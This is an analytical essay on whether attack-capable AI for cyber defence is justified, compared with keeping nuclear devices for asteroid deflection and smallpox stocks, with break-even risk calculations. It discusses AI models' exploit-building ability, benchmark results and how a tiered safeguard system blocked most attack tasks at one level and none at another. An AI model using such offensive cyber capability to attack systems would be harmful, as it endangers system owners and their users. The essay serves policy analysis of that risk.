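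VulnCheck also credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. It concludes that the danger was overstated. But exploitation would also be rare if the flaws had been repaired in time, so the low count doesn't show whether Glasswing prevented attacks or found flaws that no attacker wanted.

Companies that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to these companies repairing their own software instead of going through volunteers. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that the company would gradually shift its support towards disclosing and fixing flaws and deploying patches. So the premise that the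 capability averts harm looks sound where an organisation has staff who can act on the findings, but elsewhere a model that is better at attacking mostly adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

### Where the model's advantage lay

Epoch AI examined whether Mythos Preview was a leap in capability, treating finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. In a simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses for testing, Mythos Preview completed a whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done even once.

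The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which other AI tools had already searched, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

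The clearest improvement was therefore in the skill that defenders need least. That skill was still of some use to them, because a model that can build an exploit can test whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about severity. Since human checking is the bottleneck, this could save a lot of work. But the benefit is much smaller than the word "leap" implies, and defenders could get some of it by paying for more reviewers.

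### The PHP emergency and the safer means

In October 2026, defenders had to deal with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) counts them among the flaws that AI discovered. Laracraft's *PHP2Shell* says they were in code going back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, and that an attack would take effect before any of the website's own code ran.

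The PHP team released fixes on October 21, but word of the flaws had already leaked. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of early reports, notes that Amazon later traced an attempted attack to October 17. Administrators around the world rushed to install the update. By late October there were confirmed attacks but no mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Irei asks whether the alarm was an overreaction, but AI did find flaws that people had missed for over a decade.

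A safer approach than AI that can attack might have prevented both flaws. They were "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors of this kind automatically. They would also help with a large share of what Anthropic's models have found, since about two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records on the Anthropic dashboard in November concern memory errors.

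But rewriting the old code could take years for a project as large as PHP. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. The two flaws on Anthropic's list that attackers exploited were both logic mistakes. One let intruders inject commands into the database of Ghost, a publishing system, and the other let them forge login sessions on a file server. Programs written in safe languages can still have serious flaws. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) describes two in Wasmtime, a Rust program whose whole purpose is to confine untrusted code.

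Formal verification can catch errors of logic as well. Engineers state precisely what a program must do and then prove mathematically that it always does so. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a real bank's website. Trying to prove that the library never accepts a forged certificate would have exposed it. But formal verification has taken a lot of labour. For seL4, a small operating-system core of fewer than 10,000 lines, the proof took researchers about 20 person-years. AI that writes proofs should reduce this work, but a proof covers only what the engineers thought to specify, and most existing software has no precise specification.

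Faster patching needs no dangerous capability, and it addresses the bottleneck that Glasswing exposed. Anthropic recommends shorter patch cycles, along with older measures that give some protection before a patch arrives, such as safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs. These measures do not reveal unknown flaws. They are also hard to apply to devices that nobody updates, which are among the targets Zhuo and colleagues expect cheap AI attacks to reach.

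A model trained only to repair would be the most direct substitute for one that can attack. It could propose a patch for a known flaw and leave the exploit to someone else. But a good way to test a patch is to rerun the attack and see it fail, so someone still needs at least an input that triggers the flaw. AI-written patches can also add new flaws, as The Hacker News notes, citing work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode. And a model that understands a flaw well enough to repair it has already done part of the attacker's work, so a model used only for repair may still be able to help with attacks.

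None of these methods can find unknown flaws in today's software as quickly or on as large a scale as AI can. The premise that nothing safer would work is therefore fairly strong for AI that finds flaws and confirms them by crashing the program, but much weaker for AI that can carry out a whole attack. This is because less dangerous models already find many of the flaws, and a maintainer can repair a flaw without seeing it used to break into a network.

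### The part that defenders rarely need

Attack-capable AI is used every day, unlike a nuclear device for asteroids. "Rare defensive use" therefore doesn't describe it as a whole, although it may describe some of its capabilities.

Anthropic evidently believes that most everyday cyber defence does not require AI that can carry out complete attacks. Its Cyber Verification Program has three levels, the most restricted of which is for work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming flaws. Anthropic tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complete attacks. At the most restricted level, the safeguards blocked 46 tasks. At the next level, which is for red teams, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards.

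Red teams do need them, but a typical organisation runs such tests only occasionally. Defenders would even more rarely need to attack a system without its owner's consent, for example to disable a server that criminals are using. None of the results from Glasswing depended on that. Among cyber capabilities, this is the closest counterpart to a nuclear explosive, since it could do the most harm and defenders have the least occasion to use it. The thousands of flaws that other people find and fix by safer means don't justify building AI for this purpose. Anyone who wants it would have to show that such emergencies happen and that taking the server down by legal or technical means would be too slow.

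However, only the safeguards separate the three levels. All three use the same model, which can do everything the filters block. A laboratory that wants the everyday benefits therefore also holds the capabilities that defenders rarely need, along with the risk of misuse or theft.

### A capability that came with better coding

A government that wants a nuclear explosive to use against asteroids has to decide to build or keep one, because improving rockets doesn't produce one. AI's ability to attack has developed less deliberately. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding. Zhuo and colleagues argue that finding and exploiting flaws is much like ordinary software development, and that a model that can reason about code can work out an attack it has never seen. Removing examples of attacks from the training data would therefore not remove the skill.

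Scores on CyScenarioBench fit this explanation. In June, Epoch AI listed Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's general models, at 16.6 percent, Mythos Preview at 29.2 percent, and its successor, Mythos 5, at 36.7 percent. By October, Opus 5.5 was completing 34 of 50 tasks, or 68 percent. The test conditions may have differed, but an ordinary release seems to have overtaken the model that Anthropic had, six months earlier, judged too dangerous to release. Better coding may not be the whole explanation, because laboratories can also train models specifically for hacking, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

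AI companies may never have made a separate decision to build AI that can attack. A company trying to build a better AI programmer could have ended up with a better attacker without anyone arguing that defence required it. But by 2026, companies could foresee this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the institute had tracked these skills since 2023 and that they were already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, points to a marked jump in Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos was announced. A company that foresees better attack skills and keeps training has decided to accept them, even if it wanted something else.

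Defence is at best one of several reasons for training the general model. It is a more natural reason for later choices, such as training a model further for security work or deciding who may use it. A government that declines to build a nuclear device for use against asteroids gives up little except the device, but a laboratory that declined to build Mythos Preview would also have given up better programming ability, with all its peaceful uses. Those uses may justify building the model, but they do not show that cyber defence needed it.

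## Weighing a rare need against a standing risk

A capability that works and has no safer substitute can still be a bad thing to own. Whoever holds it runs some risk of misuse, theft or accident every year, while the emergency that justifies it may not come for thousands of generations. To judge whether the threat is grave, and whether the capability adds less harm than it averts, people need numerical estimates of both the threat and the risk of holding the capability. Asteroids are the best place to start, because astronomers can count them.

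### How often a large asteroid hits

The classic estimate comes from the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). They took an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide as the smallest that would cause a global catastrophe. Its impact would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT and throw up enough dust to end agriculture for a time. They guessed that 1.5 billion people would die, mostly from hunger and disease, and that such impacts come roughly every 500,000 years. That averages 3,000 deaths a year, a figure they called "very approximate".

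Asteroids kill no one in almost every year, so the average annual death toll is useful only for comparisons. Tobacco was killing about 3 million people a year at the time, a thousand times as many. Sagan and Ostro expected the objection that the end of civilisation is a different kind of loss from many separate deaths. They answered that anyone who thinks so must also compare asteroids with other improbable disasters, such as a new pandemic, and show that asteroids are the most dangerous.

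Later work has changed the average only a little. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical model of the near-Earth asteroids, gives one impact by an object over a kilometre wide every 570,000 to 660,000 years. At one impact every 600,000 years and the same 1.5 billion deaths, the average is 2,500 deaths a year. The average is lower if only asteroids over 1.5 kilometres wide cause a global catastrophe.

Asteroid searches have made a much bigger difference. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids at least a kilometre wide and thought there were about 2,000. NASA has now found 874 near-Earth asteroids of that size and estimates that 50 remain undiscovered. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) reports that most surveys suggest no object this large will hit Earth in the next century. Over that period, then, the risk comes only from the 50 undiscovered asteroids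 out of about 924, and the average falls from 2,500 deaths a year to about 135.

That calculation assumes that the undiscovered asteroids are no more likely to hit Earth than the known ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) supports this assumption. It reports a simulation of 5 million near-Earth objects and concludes that the undiscovered ones probably have orbits like those of the known ones.

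The same simulation gives one impact by an asteroid over 140 metres wide about every 11,000 years. Only three of the simulated objects hit Earth, so the estimate is loose. Two hits would have given about 17,000 years, and four about 8,000. The search for asteroids of this size is about 45 percent complete by NASA's counts, with 11,373 found and about 14,000 still to find. In February, Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the share at about 40 percent (The Washington Times, 2026), and other estimates go up to 55 percent. On NASA's counts, the chance that an undiscovered one hits Earth in the next century is about 1 in 200. The search is not speeding up. The European Space Agency knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes at the start of December, but its *Newsletter December 2026* notes that this year's discoveries were a few hundred behind last year's.

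Nobody knows how many people an average impact of this kind would kill, since most would fall in the sea or on thinly populated land. If the average is one million, the undiscovered asteroids over 140 metres account for about 50 deaths a year. If it is ten million, they account for 500, which is more than the remaining kilometre-wide ones. In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum (2018) argues that the size threshold for a global catastrophe is also deeply uncertain and may not exist. He proposes that policy treat any asteroid over 100 metres as a possible threat to the global environment.

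Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, which would be 750 of the 3,000 deaths a year. Decades of searching for asteroids hardly reduce that toll, because a comet from the outer solar system may be spotted only a few months before impact. Now that most of the big asteroids have been found, much of the remaining danger may come from comets, which a nuclear device would have the least chance of stopping.

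The premise that the threat is grave still holds, because it allows for impacts being rare, and a single impact could kill more people than any war has. But the expected number of deaths per year over the next century is much lower than the well-known figure of 3,000.

### Baum's comparison of two risks

In a 2019 paper, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) made the first full-length attempt to weigh this benefit against the danger of nuclear war. He counts only the protection that a nuclear programme adds to the other defences, namely protection against the largest and most imminent collisions. He therefore excludes the benefit of deflecting a 200-metre asteroid found thirty years before impact, because another defence could deflect it.

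Baum then considers two ways the programme could affect violent conflict. It could change the prospects for nuclear disarmament, and it could change how likely states are to use nuclear weapons against each other. Nuclear weapons make a major war worse, but they may also deter it. If the asteroid programme kept more of these weapons in the world, it could therefore raise or lower the overall risk from war, depending on which effect is stronger.

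This is why Baum reaches no firm result. Asteroid risk is perhaps the best measured global catastrophic risk, whereas the risk of war depends on political decisions that nobody knows how to predict. Baum judges that the programme would raise the total risk, but he has low confidence in that judgement, so it should not settle the matter for anyone. His analysis is more useful where he asks supporters to count only the protection that nothing else provides, and opponents to say how the programme would make war more likely.

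Baum had been more favourable a few years earlier. In *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, Baum (2015) discussed a proposal by the researcher John Remo to reserve 10 or 20 devices for asteroids, far fewer than the thousands in military arsenals. He thought the idea deserved serious consideration as long as other governments could be sure that the devices were not for war, but he would have given it up if it stopped disarmament. He estimated that impacts large enough to threaten civilisation happen about once in 100,000 years, and nuclear war once in 100 to 1,000 years.

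In a broader analysis, *Accounting for violent conflict risk in planetary defense decisions*, Baum (2021) reaches the same uncertain verdict on nuclear deflection. He adds that using a nuclear explosive in space could weaken the taboo against using one on Earth. The conflict with disarmament is a problem for later decades, since it arises only if the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than it has now.

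The 2021 paper also describes a risk of war separate from nuclear deflection, which is that a government might mistake an asteroid impact for an attack and fire back. GCRI's summary of that paper mentions 15 false alarms in which people suspected a nuclear attack. None of them involved a real explosion, but an asteroid impact would. Baum lists seven past events that could have set off a war in this way, including an object that released 173 kilotons of energy above the Bering Sea in 2018, which the US military assessed as a possible nuclear event. Astronomers can reduce this danger by warning military commanders of incoming objects, so part of planetary defence's benefit to peace doesn't require explosives.

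### A break-even calculation

Baum's comparison has no agreed numbers for war, but it is possible to work backwards and ask how small the added risk would have to be. The yearly benefit of having a nuclear device ready is:

**Deaths averted per year = average deaths per year × share of cases where nothing safer works × chance of success**

Suppose that the 1994 figure of 3,000 deaths a year is right, that in a tenth of cases nothing safer than the device would work, and that the device always succeeds. It would then avert 300 deaths a year on average. Now suppose that having the device makes possible some misuse, such as a nuclear war, that would kill 1.5 billion people. If the device raises the yearly chance of such misuse by more than 300 in 1.5 billion, or 1 in 5 million, it would on average cause more deaths than it prevents.

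Catastrophic impacts come every 500,000 years, and the device is needed for one in ten of them, so it prevents a catastrophe once in 5 million years. To prevent more deaths than it causes, it must cause a catastrophe less often than that. The figure of 1.5 billion deaths doesn't affect the comparison, because it is the same for a catastrophe the device prevents and one it causes.

All of these inputs are illustrative. Kendal and colleagues say that experts widely consider nuclear devices the only option available today for objects found at short notice or over 2 kilometres wide, but nobody has reliably estimated what share of cases this covers. The table varies the other inputs while keeping deaths from misuse at 1.5 billion.

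| Average deaths a year | Share with no safer means | Chance of success | Deaths averted a year | Added yearly risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 300 | 1 in 5 million |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,500 | 1 in 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 in 10 million |
| 135 | 0.1 | 1 | 13.5 | 1 in 110 million |
| 135 | 1 | 1 | 135 | 1 in 11 million |

The less harm a misuse could do, the more added risk the benefit can offset. If the worst plausible result were an accident that killed a million people, an added risk of about 1 in 3,300 a year would cancel out the benefit of preventing 300 deaths a year.

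The last two rows use the figure for undiscovered kilometre-wide asteroids. Finding asteroids shrinks the benefit because a known asteroid either misses, so no device is needed, or gives enough warning that other methods might work. Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* estimated this effect for asteroids over 400 metres wide. Before the searches began, one was expected to hit about every 100,000 years. Once astronomers had found 37 percent of them, the rate for the rest was one in 160,000 years. At 98 percent, it would be one in 5 million years. The article expected NASA to reach 98 percent by 2020 and concluded that the need for nuclear devices would then virtually disappear.

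The arithmetic is right, but the schedule assumed that NASA would meet Congress's goal of finding 90 percent of the asteroids over 140 metres, and NASA is only halfway there. The article also left out a point in the device's favour. As the search goes on, the asteroids not yet found are the ones that astronomers would discover late, when safer methods are least likely to work. The number of threats falls, but the share of them that require a nuclear device rises. The table therefore includes a row with the share at 1. Even then, the benefit is less than half of the original 300.

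These thresholds are far smaller than the existing risk of nuclear war. Baum's lower figure for that risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and 1 in 5 million is only 0.02 percent of that. A programme to stop asteroids would therefore lose its benefit if it made nuclear war even 0.02 percent more likely. If it made war less likely by the same amount, perhaps because rival states had to work together on it, the benefit would double. Whether the programme is worthwhile depends almost entirely on a small change in the risk of war.

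If keeping nuclear devices for use against asteroids stopped the world from disarming, the added risk would be the whole risk of nuclear war, thousands of times the break-even level. But while the great powers keep thousands of warheads, reserving 20 of them for asteroids may add almost no risk. It may also add little protection, since a government could take a warhead from its arsenal in an emergency. A fair calculation would count only the risk and protection that the reserve adds.

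### When nobody knows the probabilities

The method's obvious weakness is that no one can measure a risk of 1 in 5 million a year. There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, but even if the risk had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 44 percent. This record is enough to rule out a very high annual risk, but not to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, let alone detect a change of 1 in 5 million.

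Models do not solve this problem. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses the documented close calls to estimate a yearly hazard of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for civilisations that keep nuclear weapons on high alert, the same range as Baum's. The estimate depends on high alert and other assumptions, and the risk seems to have fallen since the Cold War. The total is uncertain by a factor of ten, which is far larger than the effect a few asteroid devices might have on it.

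Sagan and Ostro described the yearly probability of misuse as "unknown but probably much higher" than that of an impact. They worried that a state could aim an asteroid at Earth, and they advised waiting until a threat appeared. They may have been right, but they gave no estimate to explain how a probability they called unknown could also be "probably much higher."

The calculation is still useful, because it shows how confident each side would need to be. Supporters of a nuclear reserve need grounds beyond a general trust in governments for thinking that it adds less than about one in several million to the annual risk. Opponents need a plausible account of how the reserve could change whether a war happens, since most of the danger from nuclear weapons exists with or without it.

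### If extinction is worse than its death toll

The philosopher Joel Marks thinks averages of this kind miss the point. *The Worst Case* (Marks 2022) focuses on objects about 10 kilometres wide, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. One of these might kill everyone, and the loss would include all the people who would have lived later. Marks grants that this loss may not be literally infinite, but thinks planetary defence makes sense only if people value humanity's survival very highly, in which case a low probability is a poor reason to delay it.

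Marks supports this with a calculation by Jason Matheny, who assumed a 1 in a million chance of an extinction-level impact over the next century, a world of 10 billion people, and a defence system costing $20 billion. Even if humanity would die out in another thousand years, the system would cost only $4,000 for each year of life it saved. American health programmes commonly value a year of life at $100,000. Marks concludes that cost does not justify going without a defence, and wants nuclear devices ready for launch or already in space.

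He also argues that an asteroid either is on course for Earth or isn't, even if astronomers would have called an impact extremely unlikely the day before they discovered it. Finding one that is on course therefore makes no one safer without a working defence against it.

This is true, but the surveys are still relevant to whether anyone should build a device. A government has to decide based on what it knows. If astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids and none is on course to hit Earth, the government has good reason to think that a device built for them would go unused. Marks's argument is much stronger for comets, because surveys can't rule out that danger in advance. He notes that an object of this size might become visible only at about Jupiter's distance from the Sun and reach Earth in less than a year, which is too little time to build anything.

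Matheny's calculation also leaves out the risk that the defence creates. Marks accepts that nuclear devices are a hazard, and argues that any technology strong enough to stop a large impact would be dangerous too. But if extinction matters more than everything else, it matters just as much when people cause it. A 1 in a million chance of extinction by impact per century is 1 in 100 million a year. A device that always worked would reduce the total risk only if it added less than 1 in 100 million to the yearly risk of extinction through war or accident.

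Whether this helps the case for building depends on how often a catastrophic misuse would kill everyone. If 1 in 20 would, an added misuse risk of 1 in 5 million a year means an added extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year, and the break-even point doesn't change. Marks's way of counting makes the device look better than the simple average does if fewer than 1 in 20 misuses would cause extinction, and worse if more would. A nuclear war seems less likely than a 10-kilometre comet to leave no survivors, which favours Marks. But the device may well fail against a comet that size, and any reduction in its chance of success lowers the break-even point in proportion.

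### Precaution on both sides

When probabilities are this uncertain, people often turn to the precautionary principle, which has a place in European Union law. It applies when an action or technology might cause serious or irreversible harm and scientists are still unsure of the risk. *Status of Human-Made Radioactive Materials in a Biophysical Constrained World* describes it as an approach to managing risk under such uncertainty. The usual advice is to act to prevent the harm without waiting for proof.

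Marks uses this reasoning to argue for building, on the grounds that a terrible impact is almost certain to come one day, nobody knows when, and it is better "to be safe rather than sorry". Sagan and Ostro use it to argue against building, saying that anyone prudent enough to worry about a risk of one in a few thousand per century should be just as prudent about catastrophes from misuse. Both harms are irreversible and both probabilities are uncertain, so the principle doesn't favor either side, and people who invoke it for one side have usually just decided which disaster to consider first.

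Better telescopes and warnings to military commanders about incoming objects both reduce the danger from asteroids without adding a weapon. Someone worried about either asteroids or nuclear war can support both measures. Baum (2018) argued for erring on the side of caution in this broader sense, with more effort to prevent both asteroid impacts and accidental nuclear war. These measures leave the hard choice about nuclear devices unresolved, but they reduce the need for the devices.

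### The same calculation for attack-capable AI

GCRI lists advanced AI as another risk-risk tradeoff, and the break-even formula is fairly easy to apply to it. The benefit of attack-capable AI is the yearly harm from cyberattacks, times the share of that harm that nothing safer would prevent, times the chance that defenders act on what the AI finds.

Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year. By November, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, which is some evidence of how often defenders act. There is no estimate of the share of this harm that nothing safer would prevent. If it were 1 percent, and defenders acted 12 percent of the time, the benefit would be $500 billion × 0.01 × 0.12, or $600 million a year. An added 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a misuse that did $600 billion of damage would cancel this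 benefit.

That threshold is far higher than 1 in 5 million because cyberattacks happen every day, so the benefit does not depend on a rare emergency. But it is not reassuring, because the 1 percent and the size of the misuse are both invented. The 12 percent is only a stand-in, since criminals might never have used some of the patched flaws. If the share were a tenth of a percent, the threshold would be 1 in 10,000.

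Laboratories could gather some of the missing evidence by experiment. They could give one group of organisations an older model and a similar group a stronger one, with the same budget and staff, and compare how many serious flaws each group fixed and how many break-ins it suffered. Attacks are common enough that a year or two might show a difference, whereas asteroid impacts are too rare for such an experiment.

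The standing risk is much harder to estimate than the need. There are counts of flaws, test scores and incident reports, but no yearly probability that a stolen or misused model causes a catastrophe, and no agreed estimate of how bad the worst attack would be. The history is also very short. Nuclear weapons have existed in roughly the same form for eight decades, whereas an ordinary Anthropic release seems to have overtaken Mythos Preview's attack skills within about six months. A safe year with one model is therefore weak evidence about the next model.

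The formula is also reliable only if building the defense does not increase the threat. This holds for asteroids, since building a nuclear device does not make impacts more frequent. But building attack-capable AI may increase the number of attacks if criminals steal the model, copy its methods or learn from its published results. Part of the $500 billion in harm would then result from the decision to build the AI, and a laboratory that counted the whole sum as harm to be averted would overstate the benefit of building it.

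## Building in advance or waiting for the threat

Waiting for a threat before building a defence is safe if the warning time is longer than the time needed to build the defence, get it into place and let it take effect. For asteroids, engineers can estimate these times. For AI, it is less clear what would count as a warning, and building the capability may make the threat arrive sooner.

### The case for waiting

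Sagan and Ostro made the case for waiting in 1994. They put the odds against finding a civilisation-threatening asteroid on course for Earth during the twenty-first century at 5,000 to 1. A telescope survey would probably spot such an asteroid decades or even centuries before it arrived, so governments could put off building any means of deflection until one was found and "lose almost nothing" in safety. Because technology would improve in the meantime, a later system would probably be cheaper and safer. Building early would only add years in which someone could misuse the system.

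Much of this has held up. Sagan and Ostro supported a proposed survey called Spaceguard, whose planners expected to find more than 95 percent of kilometre-wide asteroids within 30 years for $300 million. After 32 years, the share was just under 95 percent by NASA's counts. Safer technology also arrived. In 1994 Sagan and Ostro set aside ramming and other non-nuclear methods as too weak or unlikely to be ready soon, but NASA's DART spacecraft moved an asteroid by ramming it in 2022.

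Decades of warning is a much weaker assumption for smaller asteroids. In the simulation of the Rubin telescope, half of the impactors over 140 metres wide gave less than 1,218 days' warning. Cano, Barbee and colleagues (2025), in *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios*, allow at least three years to design, build and launch a spacecraft that only flies past an asteroid. A warning of 1,218 days would then leave about four months for the flight and for the push to take effect, so some of the work would have to start before anyone had found the asteroid. The spacecraft is the slow part, since states with nuclear weapons already have the explosive. They could develop a carrier and practise on harmless asteroids without assigning any warheads to the project.

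### Comets and untested devices

Sagan and Ostro raised the hardest case for their own view, a comet from the outer solar system that gives only a few months' warning. Gas and dust also hide its solid core and make its path harder to predict. They still opposed building a defence against comets in advance, because they thought the world probably could not afford an adequate one and that it would bring even less acceptable risks. They hoped detectors far from the Sun would one day lengthen the warning.

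Until such detectors exist, waiting means accepting the danger from comets. But storing a warhead would not remove that danger either, since just preparing the rocket usually takes a couple of years. Only a complete system, ready to launch at short notice, could respond within months, and maintaining one is a much bigger commitment than keeping a few old warheads.

The other main reply is that an untested device may fail. Osburg and colleagues think it is critical to test the whole system well before anyone needs it, because it may have to work on the first attempt after years in space. They also want governments to start negotiating about tests soon, since the countries concerned may find it harder to agree once astronomers know where an asteroid will fall.

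Alexis Blanc, a political scientist who wrote part of the same paper, explains that when there is no known threat, rival states may take a nuclear test in space as a sign of aggression and arm themselves in response. The results could also help a military improve its missile defences or anti-satellite weapons. One compromise would be to test everything except the explosion, by flying the spacecraft, its guidance and its trigger to a harmless asteroid with a dummy device. This would catch many likely failures, though it could not show how hard the explosion would push the asteroid.

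### Asteroid 2024 YR4

An asteroid called 2024 YR4 has tested some of these arguments. A telescope in Chile, part of the NASA-funded ATLAS warning system, found it on December 27, 2024, and astronomers calculated that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. The estimated chance of an impact peaked at about 3 percent on February 18, 2025, and within five days new observations had ruled out an Earth impact. The chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon then rose to about 4 percent by the time it faded from view in May. By then, the James Webb Space Telescope had shown that it was about 60 metres wide.

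A lunar impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 would not have threatened people on the ground, but the debris could have raised the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit to 1,000 times the normal level for a few days. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) worked out what spacecraft could do about the asteroid. The best time to launch an inspection mission was late 2028, about three years after they wrote.

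They judged a gentle push impractical. In November 2028, when the asteroid would be closest to the Sun, changing its speed by 0.22 centimetres per second would have been enough to make it miss, even in the worst case. Fifty days before impact, the change needed would have been 310 centimetres per second, which would have shattered the asteroid. Even the early push was risky, because the asteroid's mass could have been anywhere from about 51,000 to 711,000 tonnes, and a push that was safe for a heavy asteroid might have broken a light one.

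Deliberately breaking up the asteroid was more promising. A spacecraft carrying a nuclear device could launch between late 2029 and late 2031, and one that rammed the asteroid could launch between April 2030 and April 2032, so the non-nuclear method stayed available until later. The nuclear plan also had the kind of problem that worries Osburg. In simulations, the radar that would trigger the explosion worked at approach speeds of up to 15 kilometres per second but usually failed at 20 or more. Engineers could adjust it if they had time, but a government that launched a stored device in a hurry might not discover the problem until it was too late.

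Astronomers did not expect to see asteroid 2024 YR4 again until 2028. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that a team found two narrow opportunities in February 2026 when the Webb telescope might detect it. Webb succeeded both times, though the asteroid was about 25 times fainter than the faintest objects visible from the ground. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, the new data made the uncertainty about the 2032 encounter more than 30 times smaller. On March 5, NASA (2026) announced that the asteroid would pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface, based on a more precise estimate of its orbit rather than any change in the orbit itself.

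This is good evidence for waiting. A government that began a nuclear mission in February 2025 would have spent a year on an asteroid that was always going to miss. When NASA established that it would miss, the earliest launch date for breaking it up was still more than three years away. Sagan and Ostro had also predicted that better surveys would reveal thousands of near misses before a real threat, and that frightened citizens might demand defences against asteroids that posed no danger.

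But the warning came only eight years ahead, and waiting could have turned out worse. Without the Webb observations, the estimated chance of impact would have stayed at 4 percent until the asteroid came back into view in June 2028, only a few months before the best launch dates for a spacecraft to inspect it. Agencies would have had to start building that spacecraft years earlier, without knowing whether they would need it. They might have used Janus, a pair of small spacecraft already in storage, but engineers had designed these for larger asteroids and slower encounters. The episode is therefore a reason to have telescopes and inspection spacecraft ready, but a much weaker reason to prepare a nuclear device, because ramming the asteroid would probably have been enough.

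### The 2025 exercise

Around the same time, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group was rehearsing a response to an invented asteroid. The exercise ran from August 2024 to a conference in May 2025. The asteroid's chance of hitting Earth in April 2041 was 1.6 percent at the start and 10 percent by October. As Cano and colleagues explain, designing a mission costs much less than building it, so the group recommended starting on designs before an impact was certain. Its list of missions included inspection missions, kinetic impactors and ion-beam spacecraft, but no nuclear mission.

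The second part of the story was set in April 2028, after an imaginary spacecraft had flown past the asteroid. The asteroid was about 150 metres wide and would hit somewhere along a 470-kilometre strip across Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The teams found that either four to seven kinetic impactors or two to five ion-beam spacecraft could deflect it. A single spacecraft carrying several nuclear devices could do the same.

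Governments then had to choose which way to push the asteroid. Pushing it north meant moving it only half as far as pushing it south, but a push that fell short could drop it on crowded parts of Africa or Europe. Kinetic impactors could only push it south. Engineers could not settle the requirements for the kinetic or ion-beam missions until politicians had decided, and the ion-beam mission had no time to spare. The nuclear mission could push either way and could still work when the asteroid passed near the Sun in 2034 and 2037, so it could have become the only option if politicians took a long time to decide.

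Sagan and Ostro advised waiting only until astronomers found a threat, so this does not refute them. But their argument assumes that governments will then act promptly, and here even 17 years' notice might not have been enough for a slow government. Keeping a nuclear device ready is one protection against delay. A less dangerous one is to agree in advance on how to choose which way to push an asteroid and who pays if the push goes wrong.

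### Keeping the smallpox virus

The question of timing also arises for dangers that already exist, such as the smallpox virus. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Koltsovo, Russia, kept stocks of the virus with its approval. In 1996 the organisation's member states recommended destroying the stocks by mid-1999. They then postponed the destruction so that scientists could use the live virus to develop drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests in case smallpox returned.

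American regulators have since approved two drugs against it, tecovirimat in 2018 and brincidofovir in 2021. Nobody could test them on smallpox patients, so regulators relied mainly on tests in animals infected with related viruses. The live virus was useful, but less essential than those who defend keeping it sometimes suggest. Keeping it is also risky. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a photographer at the University of Birmingham in England caught smallpox, apparently from a laboratory in her building, and died.

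Scientists published the smallpox virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported making horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. A skilled laboratory could probably remake smallpox too. This strengthens the case for destroying the stocks, because researchers who really needed the virus could recreate it. But it also strengthens the case for keeping them, because destroying them would no longer guarantee that the disease was gone, and the world would still need better drugs.

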